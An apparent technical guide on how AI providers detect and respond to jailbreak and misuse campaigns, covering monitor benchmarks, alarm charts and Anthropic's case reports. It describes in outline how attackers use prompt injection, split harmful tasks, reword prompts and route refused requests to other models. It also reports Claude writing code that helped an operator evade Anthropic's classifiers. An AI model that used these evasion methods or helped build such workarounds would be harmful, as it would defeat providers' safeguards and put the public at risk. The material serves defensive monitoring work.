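A test of the monitor can mistake false alarms for detections. A chart with an ARL of one year has about a 22% chance of a false alarm in any 90 days. If the provider plants 90-day campaigns and counts every alarm as a detection, a chart that doesn't respond to campaigns will seem to catch about 22% of them. The provider can run each test twice, with and without the campaign, to see which alarms the campaign caused. It can then score early alarms higher than late ones, as Fawcett and Provost proposed.

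Real campaigns have less regular shapes. Piet and colleagues built a simulation from 2023 votes on a jailbreak website. In it, novices choose a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its net votes, while experienced users favour those whose votes are rising fastest. A provider could use this model to plant campaigns in which one method fades as another takes over. But the model introduces each jailbreak on the day its votes peaked, so it leaves out the weeks when the jailbreak was still spreading. Those weeks matter little for testing a classifier but are needed to measure detection delay.

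Replays also can't show whether an alarm reaches the right people. The provider can test this a few times a year by having test accounts send the live service enough flagged requests to set off a cluster chart, without warning the reviewers. It should then remove those requests from the baseline.

### Good scores and badly timed flags

The misuse monitoring benchmark from Pramod and colleagues shows how much a test can miss if it ignores timing. It contains about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful task into requests that look innocent. In others, the agent reads a message with a hidden malicious instruction, an attack called prompt injection.

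Each harmful transcript has a "harm window", which runs from when the agent first commits to a harmful action until it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit if its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68. A flag on message 1 would interrupt work that still looked innocent, and one on message 71 would be too late to stop the theft.

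The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations and allowed each to flag up to 10% of benign transcripts. The table gives results on the split-up tasks for four monitors that all run on the same model. The thresholds used for the last two columns can differ.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
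| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, with the whole conversation as context | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that another model has extracted | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. Almost all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The scoring is strict, and accepting flags up to four messages early raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points. The monitor that judged intent also did little better than chance on prompt injection, with an AUC of 0.52, while the one that judged actions scored 0.985. A provider should therefore plant several kinds of attack in its own tests.

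The monitors also flagged harm that never happened. This matters more for a chart of daily flags than flagging a few messages early, which makes no difference to the chart. Pramod and colleagues made copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most models. A chart based on such flags would measure attempts, so it might not change when a method that used to fail began to work.

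The benchmark does not yet cover jailbreaks, and a single model wrote all the agents' replies and tool results. Language models also labelled where the harm began in the split-up tasks. When a different model relabelled 40 transcripts, it chose the same message in 67.5% of them, so some of the "early" flags may be early only by one model's judgement.

### From the alarm to the cause

Anthropic describes its threat intelligence work in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen safeguards and share what it learns. An alarm on a daily count needs an extra step before investigation, because the count may have changed for harmless reasons.

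The on-call analyst should first check the release log for any change to a classifier, a model, a product or a large customer around the time the flags rose. To test whether a new classifier caused the rise, the analyst can run it on a day's exchanges from before the alarm. If it flags 5,200 of them and the old version flagged 5,000, the new classifier alone can explain a rise of 200 flags a day. A new model is harder to rule out as the cause, because people also try more jailbreaks after a release. Even when the date of a change matches the rise, the analyst should read some of the flagged exchanges before closing the case.

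The analyst then estimates when the rise began. The best single guess is the day after the CUSUM was last at zero, but with 5% extra variation this can easily be off by a week, so it is safer to start reading a week earlier. For a campaign that grows slowly, the estimate will usually be several weeks late, because the CUSUM keeps falling back to zero while the campaign is small.

A provider that keeps exchanges for only 30 days will also have deleted nearly eight weeks of evidence by the time the slow campaign that grows by two flags a day triggers an alarm. Daily counts and cluster labels take little space, so the provider can keep them for years.

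Next, for every region, product, harm category and cluster, the analyst compares the count since the estimated start with the expected count. If one cluster has 2,600 flags where the provider expected 26, that cluster is almost certainly the source. An even rise everywhere suggests the cause is the classifier, a news story or a jailbreak that has already spread widely. If only the chart of total flags raised the alarm, the jailbreak may not fit any existing cluster. The analyst can look for it by clustering the flags from before and after the start together and checking which groups contain almost only recent flags.

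The accounts behind a cluster help show what kind of campaign it is. Hundreds of old accounts with varied histories suggest that people are copying a method. A group of new accounts that send the same text suggests a single operator. One business account could belong to a reseller or to a customer whose key was stolen. Attackers can keep using a stolen key for some time, and Anthropic describes one who did so for roughly three weeks.

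Reviewers then read a random sample of the flagged exchanges. Fifty may be enough for a distinct cluster, but a rise with no clear source needs about 500. Reviewers should also read some unflagged exchanges that resemble the flagged ones, to see how much of the campaign the classifier is missing.

### Checking whether the method works

The right response depends on whether the jailbreak works on the current model. Piet and colleagues developed a test for this, which they call active monitoring. It starts with exchanges in which a moderation tool judges the answer harmful. A language model separates the jailbreak template from the harmful request inside it, which it did correctly 95% of the time. The system then puts ten other harmful requests, each about a different type of harm, into the template and sends them to a model. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the template counts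 as a jailbreak.

On the same 2023 data, active monitoring found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with a false positive rate of 1%. Its main advantage is that it needs no examples of a jailbreak method in advance. In a test on prompts from AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that write jailbreaks, it caught 51% of the AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the GCG prompts that had produced harmful answers. A classifier trained on earlier jailbreaks caught 10% for AutoDAN and 14% for GCG.

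At a 1% false positive rate, the imaginary service would get about 100,000 false positives a day, so the provider can't use the results from all its traffic. After an alarm, though, it needs to test only the few hundred exchanges in the sample. It should send the test prompts to its own model, because Piet and colleagues used a small open model, Mistral-7B, that may be easier to jailbreak. A negative result doesn't prove that a prompt is harmless, since a jailbreak written for one request fails when the system swaps in another.

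### Choosing a response

The provider can watch the campaign, patch its safeguards, restrict accounts or ban them. It can also combine these, for example by patching a classifier and banning the operator who sold the method.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | The model refuses nearly every attempt, or the harm is minor | The method may start to work |
| Patch the classifier or the model | The method works and many unrelated people are using it | More innocent requests blocked, and a new baseline |
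| Restrict accounts | The harm could be severe but the evidence is incomplete | Innocent customers lose some access |
| Ban accounts | Several kinds of evidence point to deliberate, serious misuse | Wrongful bans, and operators who open new accounts |

An identity check is a useful restriction because an honest customer can pass it. Anthropic can require one when it finds signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

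When many accounts belong to one operator, the provider has to choose between banning them as it finds them and waiting until it has found them all. Immediate bans stop some harm but warn the operator. When resale networks are used for distillation, Anthropic first tries to attribute the activity to an organisation so that it can act against the whole network. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case where Anthropic moved faster. A Chinese state-sponsored group was targeting roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them during the ten days it spent mapping the operation. Waiting makes sense against a distiller, who needs millions of answers, but not against an intruder already inside a victim's network.

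The provider has to reset the chart however it responds to an alarm. After a confirmed campaign, it sets the CUSUM to zero and leaves the campaign's days out of the baseline. If the provider only watches the campaign, 200 flags a day from it would set off the same chart about every two weeks. It is better to chart that campaign's cluster separately and subtract it from the total, so that the main chart can still detect a new campaign. If the provider isn't sure that its response has worked, it can restart the sum at half the threshold. A campaign that is still running then triggers the next alarm sooner, but a false alarm is also more likely.

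### When a classifier can't teach itself

A patch often means retraining the classifier. The method that takes the least effort is self-training, in which the classifier learns from its own labels, as Piet and colleagues tested.

Self-training works only while new jailbreaks resemble earlier ones. When the classifier misses a jailbreak, the prompt enters the next training set labeled as harmless, and the new version learns to miss it too. The table shows how the miss rate depended on the first set of human labels and on how often Piet and colleagues retrained the classifier. The false positive rate is 0.3% throughout.

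| Human labels at the start | Retraining | Missed without retraining | Missed with its own labels | Missed with new human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |

Self-training barely helped when the classifier had only one week of human labels and was retrained monthly. It also failed when, to save money, the classifier was retrained only on the half of the data it was least certain about. At a 1% false positive rate, it then missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the 2.0% it missed without retraining. TinyLlama, a smaller model, missed 5.4% when retrained on its own labels and 0.3% when retrained on human labels.

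When a provider confirms a campaign that uses a new method, it should therefore pause automatic retraining, have people label a few hundred exchanges from the campaign, and add these to the training data before retraining resumes. Active monitoring can help find these exchanges. It caught 75% of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed and that produced harmful answers.

### How Anthropic found real operations

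Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Nine were influence operations, which spread political content under false identities. Two of these investigations began with tips, one from OpenAI and one from the research group All Eyes on Wagner. Anthropic credits its own detections or investigations for the other seven.

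In one of the seven, a single person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. A program asked Claude for the same set of items each time: 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. The person generated at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches, which is three or four per account. So few requests would never be noticeable in a service's total traffic, and an account-level monitor would have had little evidence from each account. But clustering would have grouped all the batches together because they shared a fixed format. Anthropic banned the accounts and built detections around the operation's behaviour because it expected the person to return. The case is misuse but not clearly a jailbreak, since the report doesn't describe any safeguard that the person had to get past.

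In another case, in May 2026, Anthropic investigated after its biological classifier blocked a single request, for help with a grant application for research at a military institute. The project involved making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but the combination of this research and a military setting worried Anthropic enough to look further.

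Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, since the same research could also help develop vaccines.

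A single request doesn't show up in a daily total, so a provider needs people to review individual flags in the most dangerous categories, including those where the classifier blocked the answer.

The report doesn't explain what triggered the internal detections, what thresholds Anthropic uses or how long any operation ran before the first alarm, which are the details a designer of monitors would most like to know. One case gives a rough lower limit for the time to disruption. A network of about 70 fake news sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. The report covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so at least 11 weeks passed between those articles and the ban. Some of that time may have gone into the investigation, so it is a poor measure of detection delay.

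### What happens to the flags after a response

The number of flags usually falls after a ban or a patch, but misuse may not have fallen. The operator of the chikungunya platform changed the platform's software to send biology prompts to more permissive models. According to Anthropic, an automated test checked each new version with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the version failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the operator had described as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The platform's users could continue their work while producing fewer flags at Anthropic, and some still used Claude for editing.

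Suppose the reseller on the imaginary service sends 222 attempts a day and the classifier catches 200. After a ban, the reseller opens new accounts, moves half of the requests to another company's model and rewords the rest so that the classifier catches only 10%. The provider now receives 111 attempts a day and flags 11. The campaign's flags have dropped by about 95%, but missed attempts have risen from 22 to 100 a day.

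Misuse can also move between models from the same provider. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. A researcher working on bird flu used two of Anthropic's weaker models for weeks because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic counts this as a partial success, since the weaker models could give only limited help. But a chart of Fable's flags alone would show an improvement in both cases, so the provider should also chart the same harm categories across all its models.

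In the first days after a patch, flags may rise rather than fall. People whose method has stopped working tend to rephrase their requests and try again, and each failed attempt can add a flag. A provider that takes this rise as a sign that the patch failed might undo a patch that works.

To find out whether misuse has fallen, the provider needs evidence that doesn't depend on the flags it has just changed, such as counts from a frozen classifier, random audits and searches of new accounts for the operator's fixed text. It can also test reworded versions of the jailbreak on its own model every week. Other companies can report whether the operator has moved to their models, as OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan operation shows.

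Outside tips are also useful in the next replay, because they describe misuse that the provider's own monitors may have missed. The provider can trace the accounts back to their first requests, run the current charts over that period and check whether any would have raised an alarm. If none would have, it can test whether a different cluster, a lower threshold or a longer history would have caught the operation, and count the extra false alarms that change would cause.
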